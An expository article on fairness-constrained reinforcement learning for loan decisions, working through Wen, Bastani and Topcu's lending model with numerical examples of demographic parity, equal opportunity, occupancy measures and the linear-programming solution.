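# Fairness-constrained reinforcement learning in lending: lender profit and equal loan access across demographic groups

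## Background: loan decisions, group fairness and repeated decisions

Fairness-constrained reinforcement learning is a way to choose a rule for repeated decisions that earns its user as much as possible while treating groups alike on a chosen measure. In consumer lending, the user is a lender, the decisions are approvals and refusals, and the measure is usually how often people in each demographic group get a loan. Each decision affects later ones, because a lender learns whether someone repays only by lending to them, and a refusal or default can change what that person can repay later. *Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* (Wen, Bastani and Topcu, 2019; revised 2021) provides the subject's central model. The lender and the applicant have separate payoffs, and the task is to find the most profitable policy that keeps applicants' average payoffs nearly equal across groups.

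### One loan

Take a loan with principal 1 and interest *I*, and an applicant whose repayment probability (the chance of repaying a loan once they have it) is *p*. If the applicant repays, the lender gains *I*. If not, the lender loses the whole principal. The expected profit is

*pI* − (1 − *p*) = *p*(1 + *I*) − 1,

which is positive only when *p* is above 1/(1 + *I*). That is the break-even cutoff. In their simulation Wen and colleagues set *I* at about 0.173, so the cutoff is 1/1.173, or about 0.852. The bar is this high because a single default wipes out the interest on nearly six good loans. An applicant with *p* = 0.90 brings an expected profit of about 0.056, and one with *p* = 0.80 an expected loss of about 0.061. (The simulated lender also dislikes risk, and subtracts 0.01 times the standard deviation of its profit. That moves the cutoff only to about 0.856, so the arithmetic below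 leaves it out.)

A lender that knew every applicant's *p* and cared only about profit would apply this one cutoff to everybody and have no use for their race or sex. Approval rates would still usually differ between groups because their repayment probabilities are distributed differently. This can happen even when the groups have the same average. For example, a narrow group with repayment probabilities spread evenly between 0.70 and 0.90 and a wide group with probabilities spread evenly between 0.60 and 1.00 both average 0.80. A cutoff of 0.852 admits 24% of the narrow group and 37% of the wide one. If the interest rate rises to one third, the cutoff falls to 0.75, which admits 75% of the narrow group and 62.5% of the wide one.

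The distributions that Wen and colleagues fitted to credit-score data differ between the two groups in both average and spread. The average repayment probability is about 0.76 for their majority group (white applicants) and 0.50 for their minority group (Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants together). About 59% of the majority and 26% of the minority score above a cutoff of 0.852.

Hiding the group label from the lender would change none of these figures, since the lender never used it. "Fairness through unawareness" also fails because other features in an applicant's file can predict the missing label, as Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) point out in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*.

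### Equal approval rates, or equal rates among those who would repay

Demographic parity is the requirement that the approval rate be the same in every group:

Pr(approve | group A) = Pr(approve | group B).

Wen and colleagues credit the idea to *Building Classifiers with Independency Constraints* (Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy, 2009). In practice, a lender might accept any gap no larger than a tolerance ε.

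If the narrow and wide groups are equal in size, the most profitable way to achieve exact parity is to approve 32.5% of each. The lender lowers the narrow group's cutoff to 0.835 and so makes some loans that lose money on average. It also raises the wide group's cutoff to 0.870 and so rejects applicants with *p* between 0.852 and 0.870, who would have been profitable and would have received loans under a single cutoff for everyone. Together, these changes reduce the lender's profit by about 3.5%.

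Hardt and colleagues raise two objections to demographic parity, and credit much of the argument to earlier work by Dwork and others. First, a lender can satisfy parity by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. This can happen without ill will when the lender has little data on one of the groups. Second, if repayment rates differ between groups, parity would prevent even a lender who knew exactly who would repay from approving exactly those people.

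The complaint about perfect prediction is mathematically correct, but how much it should count against parity depends on why repayment differs between groups. Hardt and colleagues take the actual outcome as given and say that a predictor matching it can hardly be discriminatory. That claim is harder to defend if earlier loan refusals helped produce the outcome, a possibility that a one-decision model cannot represent.

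Their own proposal, equal opportunity, compares only the people who would repay:

Pr(approve | group A, would repay) = Pr(approve | group B, would repay).

A perfect predictor always passes this test, but the single profit-maximising cutoff generally fails it. At 0.852, that cutoff approves 26% of the future repayers in the narrow group and 43% of those in the wide group. To close the gap, the lender again needs a separate cutoff for each group. Hardt and colleagues show that two fixed cutoffs are enough, so the lender does not have to decide any application by lottery.

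Wen and colleagues keep the name equal opportunity but change who counts as qualified to anyone whose true repayment probability is at or above a chosen level, whether or not that person goes on to repay. If that level is the break-even cutoff, a lender that knows every *p* approves all the qualified applicants in both groups simply by maximising profit, so equal opportunity costs it nothing. Under this definition, profit and equal opportunity can conflict when the lender lacks information about its applicants or when the qualification level is set below the break-even cutoff.

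### A borrower who comes back

Lenders make decisions repeatedly, and a rule that looks fair when it is applied can harm borrowers later. In their survey *Fairness in Learning-Based Sequential Decision Algorithms*, Zhang and Liu (2020) give the example of a lender that equalises approvals and so lends to borrowers who default and whose credit scores then fall. They sort the literature by whether decisions change the population that the decision maker will face later, as lending decisions do.

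The usual tool for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). A small invented example illustrates its parts. In it, 80% of new borrowers always repay, 20% never do, and the lender cannot tell them apart. For the same loan as before, a new borrower's repayment probability of 0.80 is below the cutoff, so a lender considering only one loan refuses. Now suppose the borrower applies every year.

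The *state* is what the lender knows when it decides. Here, the borrower is untested, proven reliable, or a proven defaulter. The *actions* are to approve and to refuse. The *transitions* are the probabilities of each next state, given the current state and the action. Approving an untested borrower leads to "proven reliable" with probability 0.8 and to "proven defaulter" with probability 0.2, while refusing leaves the borrower untested. The process is "Markov" because these probabilities depend on nothing else, so the state must include everything that matters about the borrower's history.

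A *policy* gives the probability of approving a loan in each state. A lender that only maximizes profit never needs to randomize, because at least one optimal policy approves or rejects with certainty in every state. Wen and colleagues point out that the lender may need to randomize once a fairness constraint applies.

The last part is the *discount factor*, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a payoff once for every period of delay. With γ = 0.9, a profit ten years off counts for about 35% of its face value. If the yearly payoffs are *r*₀, *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, the lender maximises the expected value of

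*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

For the untested borrower, the first loan loses 0.061 on average. But with probability 0.8 it uncovers someone who will bring in 0.173 every year from then on, and at γ = 0.9 that prospect is worth 1.25 today. Lending therefore has a long-run value of 1.19. The lender does not have to be very patient for the first loan to be worth making, either: any γ above about 0.31 will do. The same sum for every state and action, assuming that the lender acts as profitably as it can from the following year on, gives these values:

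| State of the borrower | Approve this year | Refuse this year |
|---|---|---|
| Untested | 1.19 | 1.07 |
| Proven reliable | 1.73 | 1.56 |
| Proven defaulter | −1.00 | 0 |

The standard notation for an entry in such a table is *Q*\*(*s*, *a*), the long-run reward of taking action *a* in state *s*.

Wen and colleagues multiply these discounted sums by 1 − γ, which turns each total into a weighted average over time (1.19 becomes 0.119 a year). They weight approvals the same way to get each group's average approval rate over time, with the early years counting most, and keep this rate nearly equal across groups. If decisions never changed the mix of applicants, this condition would reduce to ordinary demographic parity for one decision.

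### Planning and learning

Anyone who knows the interest rate and that 80% of new borrowers are reliable can work out the table on paper, without any experience of lending. This is *planning*, which means finding the best policy in an MDP whose transitions and payoffs the planner already knows.

*Reinforcement learning* has the same long-run objective as planning, but some of those numbers are unknown. The learner has to try actions, observe the results and improve its policy. In lending, the trials are real loans and refusals, so the learner's mistakes harm both the lender and the applicants.

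The lender in the example learns whether a particular borrower is reliable, but it can plan for this in advance because it knows the odds of each answer. A lender that did not know the 80% figure would have to estimate it from many borrowers' outcomes, and would then be learning the model itself. Wen and colleagues work mainly on planning and treat the unknown model as an extension, although researchers class the whole subject as reinforcement learning.

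### An earlier notion, under which profit and fairness agree

Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016) address a different problem in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, the earlier paper with the most similar title. They define fairness by comparing actions within a state. A fair learner may not favour an action over one with higher long-run reward. Formally, if *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) is at least as large as *Q*\*(*s*, *a*′), then in state *s* the learner must choose *a* with at least as high a probability as *a*′. This must hold, with high probability, in every round, even while the learner still knows very little. Jabbari and colleagues require this because a more lenient rule could allow the learner to badly mistreat people who turn up during training.

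The reward in this definition is the decision maker's own, so a lender that always takes the more profitable action satisfies the definition. When two actions are equally profitable, the lender must choose them equally often, which does not reduce its profit. Jabbari and colleagues note that some optimal policy is always fair, so a lender that knows its MDP can maximise profit and still satisfy the definition.

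The fairness rule can make learning extremely slow, because the learner must choose among actions with equal probability until it is confident about which is better. Jabbari and colleagues prove this with a row of states in which "right" moves one step along and "left" returns to the start. Every state gives a reward of 0.5, except that the last may give 1. A learner without the fairness rule could go right every time to find out. A fair learner must choose at random at each step until it happens to reach the end. With 20 states, that requires 19 "rights" in a row, which takes about a million steps on average. In general, the time needed grows exponentially with the number of states. Jabbari and colleagues avoid that growth by relaxing the rule to forbid only favouring *substantially* worse actions, though the time still grows exponentially in 1/(1 − γ), which measures how far ahead the learner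 has to look.

They call their condition "weakly meritocratic" and acknowledge that it requires little. A firm can comply while favouring group A whenever A's candidates are better and choosing at random whenever B's are better. The condition requires even less in the loan setting, where applicants arrive one at a time. The only actions to compare are approving and refusing that applicant, so the condition doesn't limit how often one group gets loans relative to another. The lender with the single cutoff of 0.852 satisfies it while approving 24% of the narrow group and 37% of the wide one. Demographic parity forbids that gap, and closing it reduces the lender's profit even when the lender knows everything about its borrowers.

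## The loan model: one reward for the lender, another for the applicant

The borrower in the invented example was one of two types, and a single loan revealed which. In Wen and colleagues' loan model, an applicant can have any repayment probability *p* between 0 and 1. The lender never observes *p*, and each loan gives only a little evidence about it.

### The state is a belief

The lender holds a probability distribution over the applicant's *p*. Wen and colleagues use a Beta distribution, which has two positive parameters, α and β, and the mean

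*m* = α/(α + β).

Roughly speaking, α counts repayments and β counts defaults, so α + β measures the length of the credit record. Beta(9, 1) and Beta(90, 10) both have a mean of 0.9, but the second leaves much less doubt about *p*. The state of the MDP consists of α, β and the applicant's group, which never changes. It moves like this:

| Decision and outcome | Probability | Next α and β |
|---|---|---|
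| Approve, and the applicant repays | *m* | α + 1, β |
| Approve, and the applicant defaults | 1 − *m* | α, β + 1 |
| Refuse | 1 | α, β + τ |

The first two rows are ordinary Bayesian updating, and the third is an assumption. A refusal provides no evidence about repayment, so Bayesian updating alone would leave α and β unchanged. Wen and colleagues add τ to β because they want to study decisions that hurt people, and they assume that a refusal makes an applicant less able to repay later loans. They chose τ = 0.1 by hand, since estimating it would require data that follow borrowers over time. At that value, ten refusals raise β as much as one default.

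Wen and colleagues fit a Beta distribution to each group's credit-score data, with α = 0.653 and β = 0.208 for the majority and α = 0.488 and β = 0.483 for the minority. New applicants already have a short history when a policy takes over, because the simulated lender first approves everyone, ten times in the majority and seven times in the minority. The difference represents the shorter credit records of minority applicants.

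Take a minority applicant who repaid six of those seven loans. Suppose that the lender refuses them in the first year, then lends and gets its money back, then lends again and loses it:

| | α | β | *m* | Lender's profit | Individual reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6.49 | 1.48 | 0.814 | | |
| Year 1: lender refuses | 6.49 | 1.58 | 0.804 | 0 | 0 |
| Year 2: applicant repays | 7.49 | 1.58 | 0.825 | 0.173 | 1 |
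| Year 3: applicant defaults | 7.49 | 2.58 | 0.743 | −1 | 1 |

The individual reward is 1 for each loan, including the one that ended in default.

Under the update rule, an approval leaves *m* unchanged on average, because the likely small rise after a repayment exactly balances the less likely but larger fall after a default. A refusal always lowers *m*. Loans in this model therefore don't make people more reliable on average, and they help later creditworthiness only by avoiding the harm of a refusal.

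That harm is also much greater for people with short records. A refusal multiplies *m* by (α + β)/(α + β + τ), cutting it by about 9% when α + β is 1 and by 0.1% when it is 100. There may be reasons why refusals hurt people new to credit more, but Wen and colleagues do not give any. The pattern arises because they record the harm in the same number as the lender's evidence.

The starting values matter too. A majority applicant who had repaid six of seven loans would start at *m* = 0.846, and a minority applicant with the same record at 0.814, because the lender begins with a better opinion of the majority. The most profitable policy is race-blind, as Wen and colleagues say, in that it needs only α and β, but these already include a group average, which counts for more when the applicant's record is short.

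### The lender's reward

For each loan, the lender's reward is

expected profit − λ × standard deviation of profit,

with λ = 0.01 in the simulation. A refusal earns nothing. Applicants do not compete for a limited pool of money, since the lender decides about each of them separately. Wen and colleagues outline an extension to batches of applicants, but there the number of states grows exponentially with the size of the batch.

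The second term represents risk aversion. Wen and colleagues use it to make a plausible argument about fairness, but the argument does not follow from the formula. They argue that the lender has less data about minority applicants, which makes its estimates of their repayment probabilities more uncertain, so a risk-averse lender might refuse them even when their expected repayment rate equals that of majority applicants.

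A loan has only two outcomes, a profit of *I* or a loss of 1, so the variance of the profit is

(1 + *I*)² *m*(1 − *m*).

The penalty depends only on *m*. A longer record with the same *m* reduces the lender's uncertainty about *p* but doesn't change the total variance of the repayment outcome. Under Beta(9, 1), that variance is 0.09, of which 0.008 comes from not knowing *p* and 0.082 from chance in the individual loan. Under Beta(90, 10), the two parts are 0.001 and 0.089, which also add up to 0.09. The penalty is about 0.0035 in both cases.

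A penalty on the variation in *total* profit from a series of loans to the same person would lead the lender to prefer the longer record. If the lender's estimate is too high, it is too high for every loan in the series, so losses tend to occur together. For ten loans, the standard deviation of total profit is 1.50 under Beta(9, 1) and 1.16 under Beta(90, 10). The lender in the model instead calculates a separate penalty for each loan and adds them up, which leaves out this effect.

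### What a short record is worth to a patient lender

Looking ahead makes short records more attractive to the lender. If two applicants both have *m* = 0.8, one with Beta(0.8, 0.2) and the other with Beta(80, 20), the first loan to either loses 0.061 on average, ignoring the small risk penalty. If the applicant with the short record repays, *m* rises to 0.9 and further loans are profitable. With a discount factor of 0.9, lending to this person once, and continuing only if they repay, is worth about 0.34 in total. The applicant with the long record would have to repay 36 loans in a row before *m* reached the break-even cutoff of 0.852. Even if one loan revealed their *p* exactly, the expected gain would be less than 0.02, which does not cover the loss on that loan.

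This is a well-known result in the theory of bandit problems, in which a decision maker chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. *The Gittins Index* (2025) describes a version with coins whose chances of heads are unknown. The player's belief about each coin is a Beta distribution, and each flip updates it just as each loan updates the lender's belief. A coin's Gittins index is the highest fixed charge per flip at which the coin is still worth playing, if the player can stop at any time. Lending amounts to playing such a coin at a charge of 0.852, so the most profitable policy is to approve applicants whose index is above the break-even cutoff.

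*Structural Properties of Bayesian Bandits with Exponential Family Distributions* (2011) recounts a proof by Gittins and Wang that, for a given mean, the index falls as prior information grows. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015) compares two treatments that both have an estimated success rate of one half. The index is 0.784 for the one with four observations and 0.695 for the one with eight. A more patient decision maker values an uncertain option even more. *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* (2019) shows that for a normally distributed belief and a very patient decision maker, the index is close to the γ quantile of the belief. At γ = 0.99, the true value has only a 1% chance of exceeding that quantile.

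The minority applicant in the worked example benefits from this. At *m* = 0.814, a lender considering only one loan would refuse them. With a discount factor of 0.9, lending to them until their first default is worth about 0.05, so a patient lender would have lent to them in the first year.

Short records can still hurt applicants when the lender does not look ahead, because of the estimate itself rather than the risk penalty. A single default leaves a minority applicant below the cutoff after seven opening loans, while a majority applicant with one default in ten is above it, at 0.865. As a result, a lender considering one loan at a time would initially approve about 60% of majority applicants and 22% of minority applicants, although 26% of the minority have a true *p* above the cutoff. If minority applicants also had ten opening loans, it would approve about 27% of them. Wen and colleagues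 are therefore right to worry about short records, but in their model the harm comes from the lender's failure to look ahead.

A lender interested only in profit also has no reason to lend later to someone it has refused. A refused applicant comes back a year later with a slightly worse record, so the lender can expect no more profit from them than before, and has to wait a year for it. Refusing can therefore be the most profitable choice only if the lender expects no profit from the applicant at all, in which case it loses nothing by refusing them forever. This means that the harm refusals do to applicants does not reduce this lender's profit. The harm starts to matter to the lender when a fairness constraint requires it to lend to people it would otherwise have refused for good.

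### The access gap

The applicant's side of the model is much simpler. The individual reward is 1 if the lender offers a loan and 0 if it refuses, whatever happens afterwards. (Whether a loan is a benefit to someone who will default on it is a separate question, for the discussion of what loans do to borrowers.) For a group *z*, the discounted average of these rewards under a policy π is

*ρ*(*z*) = (1 − γ) × [*a*₀ + γ*a*₁ + γ²*a*₂ + …],

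where *a*ₜ is the share of the group's applicants whom the lender approves in year *t*. A policy satisfies demographic parity over time if the access gap is within the tolerance:

|*ρ*(majority) − *ρ*(minority)| ≤ ε.

Wen and colleagues use ε = 0.1 in their main simulation, which allows a difference of up to ten percentage points. Their algorithms can also handle more than two groups and one-sided constraints, which count a gap in only one direction.

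One way to read *ρ*(*z*) is as the approval rate on a randomly chosen date, where early dates are more likely than late ones. With γ = 0.9, the first year has a weight of 10% and the first seven years together have 52%.

The constraint limits only this average, so later approvals can make up for earlier refusals. Suppose the lender approves 60% of majority applicants every year. It could refuse every minority applicant for three years, approve 82% of them from then on, and have no access gap. With ε = 0.1, it could refuse every minority applicant for six years if it then approved all of them forever, because their average would be 0.53, which is within 0.1 of the majority's 0.6. Each refusal adds 0.1 to β, so the lender can tell from the state how many refusals there have been and doesn't need to track the year. Few lenders would find such a policy profitable, but the fairness constraint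 allows it. *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* (2022) is stricter and requires fairness at every step.

Demographic parity also doesn't restrict how the lender distributes loans within each group. If the lender always approves half of a group and never approves the other half, the group's average is 0.5. The average is the same if everyone gets a loan every other year, with half the group starting in the first year and half in the second. Both patterns satisfy demographic parity if the other group's average is also about 0.5, so the constraint doesn't protect an applicant who never gets a loan.

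The two groups also have equal weight in the constraint but not in the lender's reward, because minority applicants are about 29% of the simulated population. Raising their approval rate by one percentage point therefore adds 0.29 loans per hundred applicants, while lowering the majority's rate by one point removes 0.71. Both changes narrow the gap by the same amount. Which one costs the lender less depends on how much it would lose on the added loans and how much it would have earned on the removed ones.

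### Equal opportunity over time

The equal opportunity version uses the same formula but averages only over applicants whose true *p* makes them qualified. Wen and colleagues define the average by the applicant's initial state, so someone who is qualified at the start still counts after any number of refusals. This is sensible in a model where refusals reduce people's ability to repay, because otherwise a lender could narrow the gap by refusing qualified applicants until they were no longer qualified.

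The lender cannot see who is qualified, but it can calculate the probability from its belief. The minority applicant who repaid six of seven loans has an *m* below the break-even cutoff, but there is about a 46% chance that their true *p* is above it. A lender that refuses everyone with this record turns away many people who would have been good customers, and equal opportunity is meant to detect when this mistake affects one group more than another.

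The constraint requires equal treatment of qualified applicants in the two groups. A lender can meet it by making more exploratory loans to minority applicants about whom it has little data, by refusing more qualified applicants in the majority, or by refusing everybody. Wen and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that the constraint forces the lender to make exploratory loans.

### Whether a fair policy exists

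If the lender ignores the state and approves every applicant with the same fixed probability *c*, anywhere from 0 (refusing everybody) to 1, both groups have an average individual reward of exactly *c* and there is no access gap. Such a policy also satisfies equal opportunity. Wen and colleagues use this argument to prove that a fair policy always exists when the individual reward depends only on the lender's action, as it does here.

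At the simulation's parameter values, the average applicant has a repayment probability of about 0.68, so lending to everyone loses about 0.20 per loan. (Wen and colleagues write that they set the interest rate to make the average applicant profitable, but this does not match the values they list.) The best fixed approval probability for the lender is therefore zero. Lending to no one always satisfies the constraint, so the most profitable fair policy never has a negative expected reward.

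There may be fair policies but no best one, because the lender might be able to keep improving without reaching a maximum. This cannot happen with finitely many states, but the loan model has infinitely many, since α and β can keep growing. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) proves that a best policy still exists in such problems if certain compactness and continuity conditions hold. The loan model should meet them because it has only two actions and bounded rewards.

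The guarantee no longer holds if the individual reward depends on the applicant's situation as well as on the lender's decision. Wen and colleagues show this using an abstract example with five states and a discount factor of one half. Half of the people start in each group.

Majority members start in a state with an individual reward of 0, then move to one with a reward of 1 and stay there, whatever decisions are made. Their discounted average reward is ½ × (½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = ½.

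Minority members also start with a reward of 0, but the decision maker can take either of two actions. One sends them to a state with a reward of 0 forever, for an average of 0. The other sends them to a state with a reward of 2 forever, for an average of 1. A policy that always takes the same action in the same state therefore leaves a gap of ½ in one direction or the other. If the decision maker tosses a fair coin, the minority's average is ½ and the gap closes. Choosing the better action with probability *q* gives an average of *q*, so with a tolerance of 0.1 the policy is fair when *q* is between 0.4 and 0.6. For any tolerance below ½, every fair policy must randomise.

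If the reward of 2 becomes 0, the minority's average is 0 whatever the decision maker does, while the majority's is still ½, so no policy is fair for a tolerance below ½. The example is artificial, but the same could happen in lending if the individual reward were something like financial security. A group that starts out poorer might stay behind under every lending policy, and then a lender could not satisfy the constraint.

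The coin toss in the example is fair only in the sense that the group averages are equal before the toss. Half of the minority members do twice as well in the long run as anybody in the majority, and the other half get nothing.

In the loan model, the lender can always be fair without randomising, by approving or refusing everyone, but it may have to randomise to earn as much as possible while being fair. Hardt and colleagues could avoid randomising because they let repayment scores vary continuously, so a lender could change its approval rate slightly by moving its cutoff slightly. Here, new minority applicants can have only eight different records, from no repayments in seven loans to seven in seven. A lender that approves the best records first can approve 22%, 33% or 42% of them, but nothing in between. To reach 38%, it has to approve some of the applicants who repaid five of seven loans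 and refuse others with the same record.

An optimal policy should not need to randomise often. *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) uses a result from Altman's 1999 book on constrained MDPs to show that some optimal policy randomises at most as many times as there are constraints. The tolerance amounts to two constraints, one for a gap in each direction, but when ε is positive only one of them can be at its limit at a time. If the loan model has a finite number of states, a single lottery should therefore be enough, for one combination of α and β in one group.

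## Finding the most profitable fair policy exactly

Many policies keep the access gap within the tolerance, and the lender wants the most profitable of them. Adjusting the approval probabilities a little at a time does not reliably find it, because expected profit depends on products of approval probabilities from different years. Take the untested borrower from the earlier example, who turns out to be reliable with probability 0.8. If the lender approves untested borrowers with probability *u* and proven reliable ones with probability *v*, its expected profit in the second year includes the term 0.8 × *u* × *v* × 0.173. Later years add longer products, and the fairness constraint contains similar ones. A search can therefore stop at a policy that no small change within the tolerance would improve, even though a very different fair policy earns more.

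Wen and colleagues remove the products by changing the unknowns. They first work out how much time the best fair policy spends in each situation, then derive the policy from that. Most of this method comes from Altman's book on constrained MDPs. Wen and colleagues add the fairness constraint and observe that it fits the method as long as nobody changes group.

### Occupancy measures

A policy's *occupancy measure* gives the discounted share of time that it spends in each pair of state and action:

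*x*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − γ) × [*q*₀ + γ*q*₁ + γ²*q*₂ + …],

where *q*ₜ is the probability that, in year *t*, the borrower is in state *s* and the lender takes action *a*.

Suppose the lender always lends to untested and proven reliable borrowers and never to proven defaulters. With γ = 0.9, the first year has a weight of 0.1. The other 0.9 splits 80 to 20 between reliable borrowers and defaulters:

| State and action | *x* | Profit per year | *x* × profit |
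|---|---|---|---|
| Untested, approve | 0.10 | −0.061 | −0.006 |
| Proven reliable, approve | 0.72 | 0.173 | 0.125 |
| Proven defaulter, refuse | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.119, the same yearly profit as before. The two approval entries add up to 0.82, the borrower's average individual reward. Both totals are weighted sums of the unknowns, and *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) shows that this holds for any reward that depends on the state and action.

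The lender can't choose the entries freely, since it meets proven reliable borrowers only by first lending to untested ones. The *flow constraint* takes care of this. For every state *s*′,

Σₐ *x*(*s*′, *a*) = (1 − γ) *D*(*s*′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ *x*(*s*, *a*) *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*),

where *D*(*s*′) is the probability of starting in *s*′ and *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads there. In words, the time in a state comes from people who start in it and people who arrive from somewhere else or stay. For proven reliable borrowers, the right-hand side is 0 + 0.9 × (0.10 × 0.8 + 0.72 × 1) = 0.72, as it should be.

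The lender's problem is now to choose the numbers *x*(*s*, *a*) that maximise

Σₛ,ₐ *x*(*s*, *a*) *R*(*s*, *a*),

where *R* is the lender's reward, subject to the flow constraint in every state, to *x*(*s*, *a*) ≥ 0, and to parity:

|*ρ*(majority) − *ρ*(minority)| ≤ ε, with *ρ*(*z*) = (1/*w*(*z*)) × Σ *x*(*s*, approve) over the states of group *z*.

Here *w*(*z*) is the group's share of all applicants. The absolute value can be written as two linear conditions, so the whole problem is a *linear program*. Any local optimum is therefore also a global optimum, and a solver can find one in time that grows polynomially with the number of states and actions.

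Wen and colleagues leave out the condition that no entry be negative, but the program needs it. Otherwise a solver could enter −1,000 for lending to proven defaulters and add 1,000 to the entry for refusing them. If it did this proportionally in both groups, the flow and parity constraints would still hold, and the lender would appear to make a very large profit.

To turn the solution back into a policy, the lender divides:

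probability of approving in *s* = *x*(*s*, approve) / [*x*(*s*, approve) + *x*(*s*, refuse)].

In a state that the policy never reaches, this is zero divided by zero, and any decision will do.

One lottery is enough because the linear program has a best solution at a corner, where there are no more non-zero unknowns than equations. There is one flow equation for each state, plus one for parity if the gap is exactly at its limit. If the policy reaches every state, each state needs at least one non-zero unknown. At most one more can be non-zero, so at most one state can have both approvals and refusals.

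### Group membership has to stay fixed

Dividing by *w*(*z*) is correct only if nobody changes group. Wen and colleagues call an MDP with this property *separable*. Everyone now in the minority was in it at the start, so the entries for minority states add up to *w*(minority) under every policy. The minority's approval rate is then a sum of unknowns divided by a fixed number.

Suppose instead that the groups were the residents of poorer and richer neighbourhoods, and that some people moved after getting a loan. The time applicants spent in each neighbourhood would then depend on the policy. Each neighbourhood's approval rate would be one sum of unknowns divided by another, and a limit on the difference between two such ratios is not linear. A lender could avoid this by grouping people by their starting neighbourhood, which never changes, and recording it in the state. *Intersectional Fairness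 in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (2025), which deals with many overlapping groups, instead credits each payoff to the groups that the current state belongs to. Each group's payoffs are totalled rather than averaged, which keeps the constraints linear, but the total also depends on how often the group's members turn up.

The formal definition of separability also requires the rest of the state to evolve the same way in both groups. The proof doesn't use this condition, so the method would still work if, for example, a refusal did more harm to minority applicants.

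Equal opportunity can also be a linear constraint. The lender weights each approval by the probability that the applicant is qualified, given their record, and divides by the share of the group that is qualified at the start. The constraint is linear because these probabilities and shares are fixed numbers. The problem is harder if the state includes the qualification itself, which the lender cannot see. The program in *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* includes a label that the policy must not use, so it needs an extra condition that applicants who look alike have the same chance of approval whatever their label. This condition makes the program nonlinear because it sets one ratio of unknowns equal to another.

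### Why the solution is the best fair policy

Wen and colleagues prove that their program returns the most profitable fair policy whenever a fair policy exists. They first show that the occupancy measure of any fair policy satisfies all the constraints, which follows from the definitions.

They then show the reverse, that any numbers satisfying the constraints are the occupancy measure of some fair policy, the one that the division gives. The proof relies on the flow equations having only one solution for a given policy. If there were two, the difference between them would have to stay the same after one year of transitions and a multiplication by γ. But transitions can't increase the difference's total size, and multiplying by γ shrinks it, so the difference must be zero.

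The solver therefore maximizes profit over exactly the fair policies, so its optimal solution gives the most profitable one. If no policy is fair, no numbers satisfy the constraints.

A lender would gain nothing by considering states before the current one. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* proves that for any policy, even one that uses an applicant's whole history, some policy based only on the current state has the same occupancy measure.

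The method requires a lender willing to use a lottery, and many lenders would find a random refusal hard to defend. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* also proves that checking whether some policy without lotteries satisfies a set of constraints is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on all large problems. In the loan model the check is trivial, because refusing everyone is always fair. Finding the best fair policy without lotteries may still be hard, and that policy can earn much less than the best one with lotteries.

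### Two kinds of applicant

A small example shows the kind of policy the program produces. The interest rate is 0.2, there is only one year, and the lender can tell two kinds of applicant apart. Low-risk applicants repay with probability 0.95 and bring an expected profit of 0.14. High-risk applicants repay with probability 0.70 and bring an expected loss of 0.16. Low-risk applicants make up 80% of the majority group and 50% of the minority group.

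Without a fairness constraint, the lender approves all the low-risk applicants and nobody else, which leaves an access gap of 0.30. Exact parity forces it to choose one approval rate for both groups. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) writes one-period lending under parity as a linear program and reduces it to this single choice, since the best policy within each group follows once the lender has picked the rate. These are the expected profits per applicant:

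| Policy | Majority approved | Minority approved | Profit, equal-sized groups | Profit, 30% minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 80% | 50% | 0.091 | 0.099 |
| Refuse more of the majority | 50% | 50% | 0.070 | 0.070 |
| Approve more of the minority | 80% | 80% | 0.067 | 0.085 |
| Approve everyone | 100% | 100% | 0.035 | 0.053 |

With equal-sized groups, raising the common approval rate above 50% requires one extra loan to a high-risk minority applicant for each extra loan to a low-risk majority applicant. The lender loses 0.16 on the first and gains 0.14 on the second, so it keeps the rate at 50%. The most profitable fair policy therefore turns away three in eight low-risk majority applicants at random and gives no minority applicant a loan they wouldn't have received without the fairness constraint.

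If the lender does not use a lottery and must treat applicants of the same group and kind alike, it can reach parity only by approving everyone or no one. Its highest possible profit is then 0.035, half of what it could earn with a lottery.

When the minority makes up 30% of applicants, approving more of them becomes the better choice, because raising the smaller group's approval rate takes fewer loans. The better choice changes when the minority makes up about 47% of applicants. A bank that applied the rule separately in two towns could therefore lend more in one and less in the other, even if each group's creditworthiness were the same in both towns.

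### The shadow price

The *shadow price* of the fairness constraint is the profit the lender loses per unit of gap closed. With equal-sized groups, the lender closes the gap by refusing low-risk members of a group that makes up half of the applicants, so the price is 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.07. Closing the whole gap of 0.30 lowers profit by 0.021, from 0.091 to 0.070. With a tolerance of 0.1, the lender has to close only 0.20 of the gap, which costs 0.014. With a 30% minority, the price is 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.048. In larger problems the price can rise as the tolerance shrinks, but it never falls, because the lender uses the cheapest ways of closing the gap first.

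The shadow price also puts a monetary value on access. Dividing 0.07 by each group's share of 0.5 gives 0.14, so the lender acts as if it paid a tax of 0.14 on every majority loan and received a subsidy of 0.14 on every minority loan. With the tax and subsidy included, a loan to a low-risk majority applicant is worth exactly zero to the lender, and a loan to a high-risk minority applicant still loses 0.02.

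A regulator could not guarantee parity by imposing this tax and subsidy without the constraint. The lender would earn the same profit whether it approved all, none or any share of the low-risk majority applicants, and only a share of 62.5% produces parity. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* explains that, in general, with the right adjustments to the reward, the best constrained policy earns the highest reward, but other policies often earn just as much.

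### Equal access without more access

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, use the term *levelling down* for closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off. They object when this does nothing to help the other group, as in the example with equal-sized groups. There, refusing majority applicants doesn't free up money for the minority, because the lender has no fixed budget.

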